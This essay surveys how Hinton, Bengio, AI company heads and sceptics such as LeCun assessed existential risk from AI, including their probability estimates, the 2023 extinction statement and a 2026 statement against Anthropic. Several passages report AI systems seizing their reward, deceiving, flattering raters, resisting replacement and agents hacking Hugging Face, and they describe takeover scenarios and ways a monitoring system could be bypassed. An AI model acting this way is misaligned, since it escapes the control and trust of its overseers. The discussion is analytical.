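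Hinton discussed the subject again on 19 February 2024 in Oxford, where he gave the Romanes Lecture, a public lecture titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?". Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, reports that Hinton first listed the nearer dangers: faked voices and videos, lost jobs that could feed angry populism, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, cybercrime, deliberate pandemics and discrimination. He ranked a takeover by superintelligence above all of these and said that it was "not science fiction". He added a danger he had not stressed the year before, that several superintelligences might fight each other and destroy natural resources. He no longer thought, as he had at the beginning of 2023, that all this was several decades away.

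Hinton called climate change a much easier problem than AI, since everyone knows the solution is to stop burning fossil fuels. He had no such solution for AI. In 2023 he had said that stopping AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries competed. In Oxford he asked for far more researchers to work on controlling AI.

By September 2026 Hinton was putting the argument about goals more carefully. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview with The Atlantic in which he imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He thought a moderately intelligent AI might get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton thereby accepts much of Thorstad's reply to Russell's cancer example. But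 he thought that even a well-meaning superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

### Bengio's hypotheses

Bengio began to worry when he tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and saw that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He describes the change as more emotional than intellectual. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting report that he wondered whether his grandson, then one year old, would have a life in twenty years, and whether he would live in a democracy. "I couldn't just go on with my usual research activities," Bengio said.

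He had signed the pause letter in March. In May he set out his reasons in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay on which Hinton had given comments. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. From two hypotheses he derives three claims:

1. *Hypothesis:* machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines.
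2. *Hypothesis:* a computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because computers have other advantages.
3. *Claim:* somebody could therefore build a superintelligent AI that acts on its own and pursues goals.
4. *Claim:* such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity.
5. *Claim:* somebody could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know how to build superintelligence.

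Bengio says that rejecting the first hypothesis would require believing either that human intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what brains are made of, not only on the computations they perform. He supports the second hypothesis with Hinton's point about copies and adds that a computer can read the whole internet. He concedes that evolution has given brains useful tricks that AI still lacks. The claim about building a goal-directed superintelligence also depends on the premise that methods for training systems to pursue goals will keep working as the systems become more intelligent. Those methods already worked to some extent in 2023.

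Bengio's example for the fourth item resembles Hinton's. People ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population because they did not make clear what counted as harm. Bengio accepts that harm might not follow and that researchers might learn to align such systems well enough. But he says they had not yet done so, and that a small error in the goals of a much more powerful system could have very large effects.

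Bengio argues that somebody could build such systems. His definition of a potentially rogue AI covers any system that *could* do catastrophic harm, so the fourth item is true almost by definition, as he says himself. The argument therefore shows only that a dangerous AI is possible if the hypotheses are true. To address how likely one is, he turns to the ways people might come to build it.

The simplest way a rogue AI could arise is through malice. If the method for building one became public and the hardware cheap, a single person who wanted to kill everyone could use it. By comparison, a nuclear weapon takes a lot of money and expertise to make, and one bomb destroys one city. The safeguards of 2023 did not reassure Bengio, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests and users found ways around the training within months.

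The other ways don't require anyone to intend harm. An army might give an AI more independence so that it fights better in a cyberwar, and the AI might come to treat people as obstacles. Or an AI might find that it can obtain its reward without doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal kept pressing a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of its own brain until it starved. An AI that had seized control of its reward might care more about keeping that control than about anything people wanted from it. Competition makes all this more likely, a point for which Bengio cites Hendrycks's paper on natural selection.

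Bengio explains misalignment by comparing AI to companies. Society wants companies to supply useful things without doing harm, but it cannot write that down as an exact rule, so it tells them to make a profit within the law. A company may then pollute and pay the fine because that is cheaper, or lobby to change the law, which amounts to rewriting its own instructions. AI might lack a check that companies have, since a company can act only through employees, who can refuse an order or report a crime.

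Bengio recommended a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and international treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He also wanted better mental health care and less inequality, so that fewer people would want to destroy the world. He rejected the idea of a world government that watches every citizen, because he expected such a government to focus mostly on staying in power.

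### The objection that defenders will also have AI

The Center for AI Safety summarised Bengio's essay in its newsletter, and a reader objected to the argument. By the time a rogue AI appeared, the reader said, people would have powerful AI systems of their own, and Bengio had not shown that it could beat them.

Another reader suggested two reasons why defensive AI might not stop a rogue system. If AI learned to improve itself quickly, the first rogue system might appear before the defenders had anything comparable. A defensive AI also has to be safe as well as powerful, so the people building it may fall behind those who care only about power.

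Bengio replied that attacking may be easier than defending. Somebody who releases an engineered virus can prepare in secret and needs to succeed only once. The defenders have to protect everyone, and even if an AI designs a vaccine in minutes, people still have to manufacture it and give it to billions. In 2023 he proposed that governments pay for laboratories to develop defensive AI in advance. His reply is convincing for viruses but less so for software, where a program's owners can use the same AI as the attackers to find its flaws first, provided they get the AI in time and install the repairs.

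By July 2024 Bengio had heard many more objections, several in debates with LeCun. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), he answers the claims that AGI is impossible or far off, that a superintelligence would naturally be kind, that companies and existing laws will keep it under control, that treaties cannot work, and that publishing the most powerful models would make everyone safer. He responds to the claim that AGI is far off by pointing out how quickly AI has been improving.

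He also answers critics who liken fear of AI to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. The critics say that fear of AI likewise multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss until any precaution looks worthwhile. The comparison is fair only if the probability really is tiny, and a homeowner who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of fire can justify buying insurance without Pascal's reasoning.

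### How they arrived at their percentages

In July 2023, Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, which is higher than his estimate.

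The missing factor is defence. Bengio thought people had perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such an attack. If *p* is the chance that somebody or something launches one, then

0.5 × *p* × 0.5 = 0.2, so *p* = 0.8.

"Better than even" must therefore have meant about 80%. If it had meant 51%, the total would have been only about 13%. The total also excludes any catastrophe from human-level AI more than a decade away, and it does not specify how many people would have to die for an event to count. Because it includes attacks by people, it is not comparable with Christiano's 22%, which covered only a takeover by AI.

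Bengio described a more careful method in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also published in 2023. Since nobody knows the probabilities, he suggested asking experts from several fields, multiplying each expert's probabilities for the steps, and then averaging the products. The order changes the result. Suppose there are three steps, and one expert gives each of them 90% while another gives each 10%. Averaging the experts first puts every step at 50% and the total at 12.5%. Multiplying first gives 72.9% for one expert and 0.1% for the other, an average of 36.5%. The second figure is higher because people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others too.

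In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the existential risk from AI was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10 to 20% because other people he respected thought it was lower. Somebody who believes 50%, and whose colleagues all say zero, would arrive at 10 to 20% by giving their own opinion between a fifth and two-fifths of the weight. This is reasonable when equally well-informed people disagree. But a journalist who then averages Hinton's public figure with LeCun's counts the sceptics' opinions twice, so the higher figure is the right one to use in that average.

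Hinton's public estimate of the risk from AI has hardly changed, although he has applied it to different periods. It was about 10% in 2023. Late in 2024, shortly after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told BBC radio that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20%, as NDTV reported. In September 2026 the BBC asked him about an Anthropic researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

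A 10% chance per decade comes to about 27% over thirty years, which implies a good deal more alarm than the 2024 estimate of 10 to 20% over the same period. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, quotes Hinton as saying that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less.

Yet a month later Hinton was again talking about 10 to 20% over the coming decades, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the exact numbers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number had no basis in science or research. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports Hinton's answer that he was not predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that the danger was real. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. Huang is right that the figure isn't based on measurement,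 but neither is a figure close to zero. Hinton told the BBC that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%.

### Hinton's search for a solution

In the 2024 radio interview, Hinton said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Drawing on this example at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give a superintelligence something like a maternal instinct, so that it would not want to get rid of people. He thought that trying to keep it submissive would fail because it would find ways around any restraint.

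He admitted that he did not know how to make an AI care about people. Evolution took a very long time to make mothers care about their babies, and a developer who could reliably make an AI care about people would have solved most of the alignment problem. The proposal also carries considerable risk, because if the AI cared about people in slightly the wrong way, they would be no more able to correct it than a baby is to correct its mother.

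His political advice has become more urgent. In September 2026 he briefed US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, much as regulators check medicines before they go on sale, and compared good regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. By November he also wanted development to slow down, though in 2023 he had thought it naive to expect anyone to stop. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes his complaint that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence.

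### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would understand the world but have no agency. In June 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build such an AI, with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that his reasons included evidence that the leading models had begun to deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

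Bengio calls the system Scientist AI. It is supposed to explain the world without pursuing goals, and to answer questions with probabilities instead of a confident yes or no. It would first be used to monitor other AI systems. Before an AI agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm and block it if the risk was too high. The proposal also gives a fuller answer to the reader who said that defenders would have AI, because it describes a defender that people might be able to trust.

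Bengio's 2023 essay contains two reasons to doubt the Scientist AI proposal. He noted that programmers had turned language models, which had little agency, into agents by adding a simple program called Auto-GPT. Somebody could do the same to a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. He also noted that knowing how to build a safe system does not stop others from building dangerous ones. A Scientist AI used as a monitor protects people only from the agents whose owners install it, and it slows those agents down, so competitors have a reason to leave it out.

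After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Bengio's *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) called such incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two days later, his longer piece, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, explained how training leads to such behaviour. Once a model can imitate human text, developers reward it for correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters like. After training, the model goes on acting as if the rewards were still coming. It learns to flatter if raters prefer flattery to the truth, and it behaves as though it wanted to survive if staying in operation helps it complete its tasks.

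Imitating human text may also lead models to resist replacement, because the people who wrote it want to survive. Bengio therefore trusts imitation less than Belrose and Pope did. He presents these explanations as hypotheses, and the remedy depends on which is right. If models resist replacement mainly because their training text contains so many stories about survival, developers might fix the problem by changing that text. If models resist because survival helps with almost any task, more capable models should be better at resisting, and more training of the same kind would make the problem worse. Bengio thinks both causes contribute, and expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

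## Company heads and the extinction statement of May 2023

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, but at the end of May 2023 they joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a statement on extinction risk. According to the 22-word statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies.

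Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on 30 May. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Hendrycks said that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger and about what to do, and that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". The center first showed the statement to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees also signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication.

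Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a related aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A researcher who thinks few colleagues share a fear has good reason to keep quiet about it, and those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of signatories solves that problem by showing who else is worried, even if the sentence they signed is vague.

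The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies who had just asked the Senate for more regulation, was also missing. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, is not among the prominent names the center lists, though two co-founders of his company xAI are.

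Signing the statement did not commit anyone to do anything. People could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, whether they feared misuse or loss of control, and whether or not they wanted new laws. The three companies could carry on as before, whereas following the pause letter would have interrupted their work for six months.

The statement also made a weaker claim than many readers thought. It called both AI extinction risk and nuclear war priorities, which does not make them equally large or equally likely. But the center's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline, and Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) described the statement in similar terms. The statement is good evidence that its signers thought extinction possible enough to deserve attention. One has to look at what each of them said elsewhere to learn how likely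 they thought it and what they proposed to do.

### Sam Altman

Altman made his bluntest statements early in 2023. In January he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", although he worried more about accidental misuse in the short term. In February he wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was some chance Yudkowsky was right.

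Altman was milder at a Senate hearing on 16 May, and far less specific than he had been in January. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records that the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that his biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Blumenthal later quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus, who was also testifying, objected that this was not Altman's worst fear and that the senators ought to find out what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

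His policy proposals at the hearing went further than his description of the danger. He told the senators that government intervention "will be critical", as CNN (2023) reported, and proposed a new agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke licences. He also wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, with outside experts checking the results.

Six days later Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote openly about existential risk in the company's essay *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and restrict how it used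 its systems. They suggested that the leading developers might also agree to limit how fast the most capable AI improved each year. These measures were much stronger than a six-month pause, but they were meant for later, and the essay set no date or threshold for them.

Altman's emphasis had changed by the time he next testified in Congress, in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would be, Altman answered "disastrous". The question was loaded, but a licence is a form of prior approval. That October he said the chance of catastrophe was big enough to take seriously, but he didn't give a number.

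In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman returned to the subject at the United Nations. He warned the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He said companies should train a model only if they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control.

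Taken literally, this would stop OpenAI from training new frontier models, because Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of losing control within a year, published two weeks earlier, is forty times the lower of Altman's two figures. Whether it would do so in practice depends on what counts as a strong case and who judges it.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis had worried about AI for longer than Altman but spoke of it more cautiously. In January 2023 he told TIME that some people working on AI were like experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and urged the industry not to move fast and break things. In October he told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat the delay with AI. He has avoided giving a probability of catastrophe. In February 2024 he said only that the chance was above zero and worth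 researching very carefully.

Legg, his co-founder, had been far more explicit in his 2011 interview, but he rarely said anything so stark in public after Google bought DeepMind. In October 2023 he still gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, about what he had said more than a decade before, and he repeated the estimate in late 2025. He defines AGI as a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, so his forecast is not directly about superintelligence.

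At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. No head of a leading laboratory backed a pause in 2023, even on those terms, although the pause letter called for one that included every key developer.

### Dario Amodei

When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, he ranked the dangers of AI by how soon they would arrive. He said bias and misinformation were already present, and systems independent enough to threaten humanity as a whole were furthest off. He spent most of his time on a danger in between, warning that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that most people were missing to make biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help.

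On a podcast that October, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. That range covered AI systems going wrong by themselves, people or countries misusing them, and societies failing to cope, so it is much broader than Christiano's 22% for a takeover. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". This was the top of the range he had given two years before, though it was reported in headlines as news.

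Anthropic's private pitch to investors in the spring of 2023 had a different tone from its Senate testimony. The company wrote that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Both the pitch and the testimony may have been sincere, since a company that expects AI to be enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to want to own it. Anthropic spoke mainly about the dangers to senators and mainly about the commercial advantage to investors.

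In 2026 Amodei changed his mind about slowing down AI. In January he published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. In June Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and asked for binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory technical tests of frontier models.

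Then on 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that progress had to slow down so that safety could keep up. He thought that OpenAI's runaway agents could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his fear that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine, and he was plainly changing his view on whether slowing down was feasible.

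### Elon Musk

Musk had the strongest public record of alarm about AI and was the quickest to act contrary to it. He set up xAI on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter he signed. In April he said on Fox News that AI could destroy civilisation, and announced that he would build his own, then called "TruthGPT". When xAI launched publicly in July, he said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He planned to make the AI safe by making it as curious as possible, since he thought a curious AI would find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. However, an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them.

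In March 2024 Musk, citing Hinton, put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20%, and added that the likely benefits outweighed the risk. In July 2025, while presenting a new xAI model, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. In September 2026 he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic was by then a major customer of Musk's data centres.

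### The argument for building it first

All these men were building something that they said might kill everyone. In their essay on superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons for building it. They expected benefits, from education to economic growth, and they thought stopping its development would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since the rewards were huge, the cost of building it fell every year and the number of developers was growing. They thought only something like global surveillance could prevent it, and even that might fail. Altman had argued much the same in his 2015 email to Musk about Google.

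Anthropic added that much safety research can only be done on the most capable models, because some dangerous behaviour does not appear in weaker ones. A leading company can also set an example and speak to governments with authority.

The usual reply is that each careful developer who joins the race makes it faster. Both sides may be right, so it matters which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in disaster if a careful company builds it and a 30% chance if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20%. But if its joining makes everyone hurry, and the haste raises both risks by half, to 15% and 45%, the overall risk is back at 30%. If haste raises them by more than that, joining makes disaster more likely than staying out.

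Nobody can measure the companies' haste, but their history gives some reason to think it was considerable. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Musk set up after falling out with OpenAI, all exist partly because their founders did not trust somebody else to build advanced AI first. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

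Competition also affects how careful a company stays. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while rivals went ahead. But when Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman called it "a great idea" and made the same promise within hours. The argument for building first relies on this kind of influence, though a company gives up much less by copying a promise about inspectors than by copying a pause.

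At the United Nations, Altman denied that OpenAI was trapped in a race. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said. "We will do so in the future." OpenAI had slowed work on its new model, Astra, that August because of the model's hacking abilities. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, had released new models since calling for a slower pace. If a leading company can slow down whenever it chooses, the claim that someone else would immediately build the same thing is a much weaker reason to hurry.

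### Marketing, and rules to shut out rivals

Many critics thought the warnings were good for business. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, made the best-known accusation in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists could use that fear to argue for licences that would cripple open-source developers. LeCun, whose employer gave its models away, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulators.

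Others were more concerned with publicity than with licences. "Doomsaying is great marketing," an opinion piece in Undark argued, because a technology that could end human existence must be enormously important. An article carried by Government Technology (2023) quotes the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant, who had made the same point about Altman in March. It also reports speculation by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz that the Center for AI Safety's undisclosed backers might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation.

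This explanation of where the fear came from fits the dates badly. Legg called AI his number one risk when DeepMind had nothing to sell, and Altman wrote about the end of humanity months before OpenAI existed. It also doesn't explain why scientists were afraid. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Open Philanthropy announced a grant of about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and in 2026 the center led a campaign against one of the companies it was said to serve.

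A company head can believe a warning and still use it to sell products. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Sarah Shoker, former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as AI in lethal weapons. The companies replied that Anthropic had asked for regulation for years and that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The warnings were also a political liability, since President Trump was calling such fears a "HOAX".

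The charge about shutting out rivals is easier to test, because it can be checked against what the companies lobbied for. Altman's proposals in May 2023 only partly fitted it. GeekWire (2023) reported that he told the senators oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. The essay on superintelligence would have exempted smaller companies and open-source projects from licences and audits. That exemption would protect a company only while it stayed small. One that grew into a serious competitor would need a licence, which OpenAI could afford more easily.

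OpenAI lobbied mostly for less regulation. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the strictest category of the EU's AI law. OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. In 2025 Brockman, who had co-written the proposal for an international inspectorate, helped finance a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigned against strict state laws on AI. A company trying to keep out rivals with a costly licensing system would have fought for one. OpenAI's conduct looks more like that of an ordinary company that praises regulation in general but resists most of the rules proposed.

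Anthropic's record is different. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that the company supported, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In September its policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and for a law letting the government block unsafe models. Ng's objection applies more directly to such a law than to anything Altman proposed in 2023. A power to block models could most restrict those that anyone can download, because their makers cannot recall them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Altman, perhaps with such critics in mind, told the United Nations that standards should not "lock in incumbents". Whether a law would do so depends on its thresholds and costs, and a company that sincerely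 fears extinction may still draft these unfairly.

### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety organised another short statement against Anthropic, whose head was among the signatories of the first. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

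Hendrycks signed both statements, as did the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, who had co-founded xAI. Gary Marcus signed only the second. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and included Guillaume Verdon, founder of the e/acc movement.

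As with the pause letter, signatories could agree on the text for opposite reasons. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, can object that Anthropic is building it, while an accelerationist who thinks the danger is imaginary can object that Anthropic uses the supposed danger to ask for rules against competitors. The list therefore shows how widely people distrusted the company, but it isn't evidence of support for any one view of the risk.

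The charges vary in strength. Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause, but it announced the change publicly, so the statement's word "quietly" is unfair. The center also complains that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for a slower pace two months earlier. The charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is partly true. The company asked for changes to the California bill before giving it guarded support, but it also backed several laws that its competitors resisted.

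Hendrycks described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This objection applies to the whole argument for building first, and would apply equally to OpenAI in 2015 or xAI in 2023. Amodei answered at the United Nations that Anthropic had the best record in the industry for preventing the risks. That may well be true, and the statement does not deny it. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing towards superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. A competitor that built the same systems without mentioning the danger would have escaped most of these charges.

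## Researchers who thought the danger remote or unreal

Yann LeCun did not share the alarm of Hinton and Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). When The Wall Street Journal asked him about it in October 2024, he called it "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

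TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put LeCun's P(doom) in the spring of 2024 at below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Those are quite different claims, because Max Tegmark, who debated LeCun in June 2023, put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times smaller than 0.01%. LeCun's figure also has no time span, so it isn't strictly comparable with Bengio's 20%, although no choice of definitions could explain a gap that large. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun was calling any such number a wild guess and made only the much weaker claim that an AI catastrophe was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

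### What LeCun thought language models lacked

LeCun and Hinton disagreed first about how clever language models were. LeCun admitted that they had surprised him, but in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from 2023, he compared them to an "off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines. He explained why in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He named four abilities of intelligent beings: understanding the physical world, remembering things permanently, reasoning and planning. He said language models had these only in a very primitive form, if at all.

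LeCun blamed this partly on training models on text. A large model was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through sight alone, about fifty times as much. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, and that an attentive reader can learn something about gravity from a joke about a dropped cup. LeCun replied that people don't bother to write down what everyone learned as a baby.

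Counting bytes exaggerates the child's advantage, since most of what the eye sees barely changes from second to second. LeCun had also made a similar prediction that proved wrong. In January 2022 he said on the same podcast that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 could explain this.

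LeCun also complained that a language model does the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while a person thinks longer about a harder problem. He expected that within a few years chatbots would plan their answers before giving them, but with a design "extremely different" from that of language models. He thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, and pointed out that people had been wrongly announcing it for the previous 12 to 15 years.

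### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun also had a mathematical argument that language models could never be reliable, which he posted in March 2023 and which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one piece of a word) and treats what it has already written as part of the text to continue. Let *e* be the chance that any given word takes the answer irreparably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* words is correct is then

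(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Better training makes *e* smaller, but that only postpones the problem:

| Chance of a fatal error at each word | 100 words | 500 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The algebra is right, but it describes a real model only if the chance of error is the same at every word, errors are independent of one another, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) sets out these three assumptions. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". A constant chance of error is also doubtful, because most words in an answer are easy. If only 10 of the 500 words involve a real decision, and each of those carries a 1% risk of error, the answer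 is right about 90% of the time.

The assumption that fails when a model can notice its mistakes is the third. Suppose the model still goes wrong at 1% of words, but once it has gone wrong it has a 10% chance at each later word of noticing and getting back on course. In a long answer, the chance of being on course at any point settles at

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%,

and it stays there however long the answer gets. The final answer can therefore be right even though the model made several mistakes on the way to it. Miranda proposes testing whether this model or LeCun's fits real systems better, particularly when a program checks each step and sends the bad ones back.

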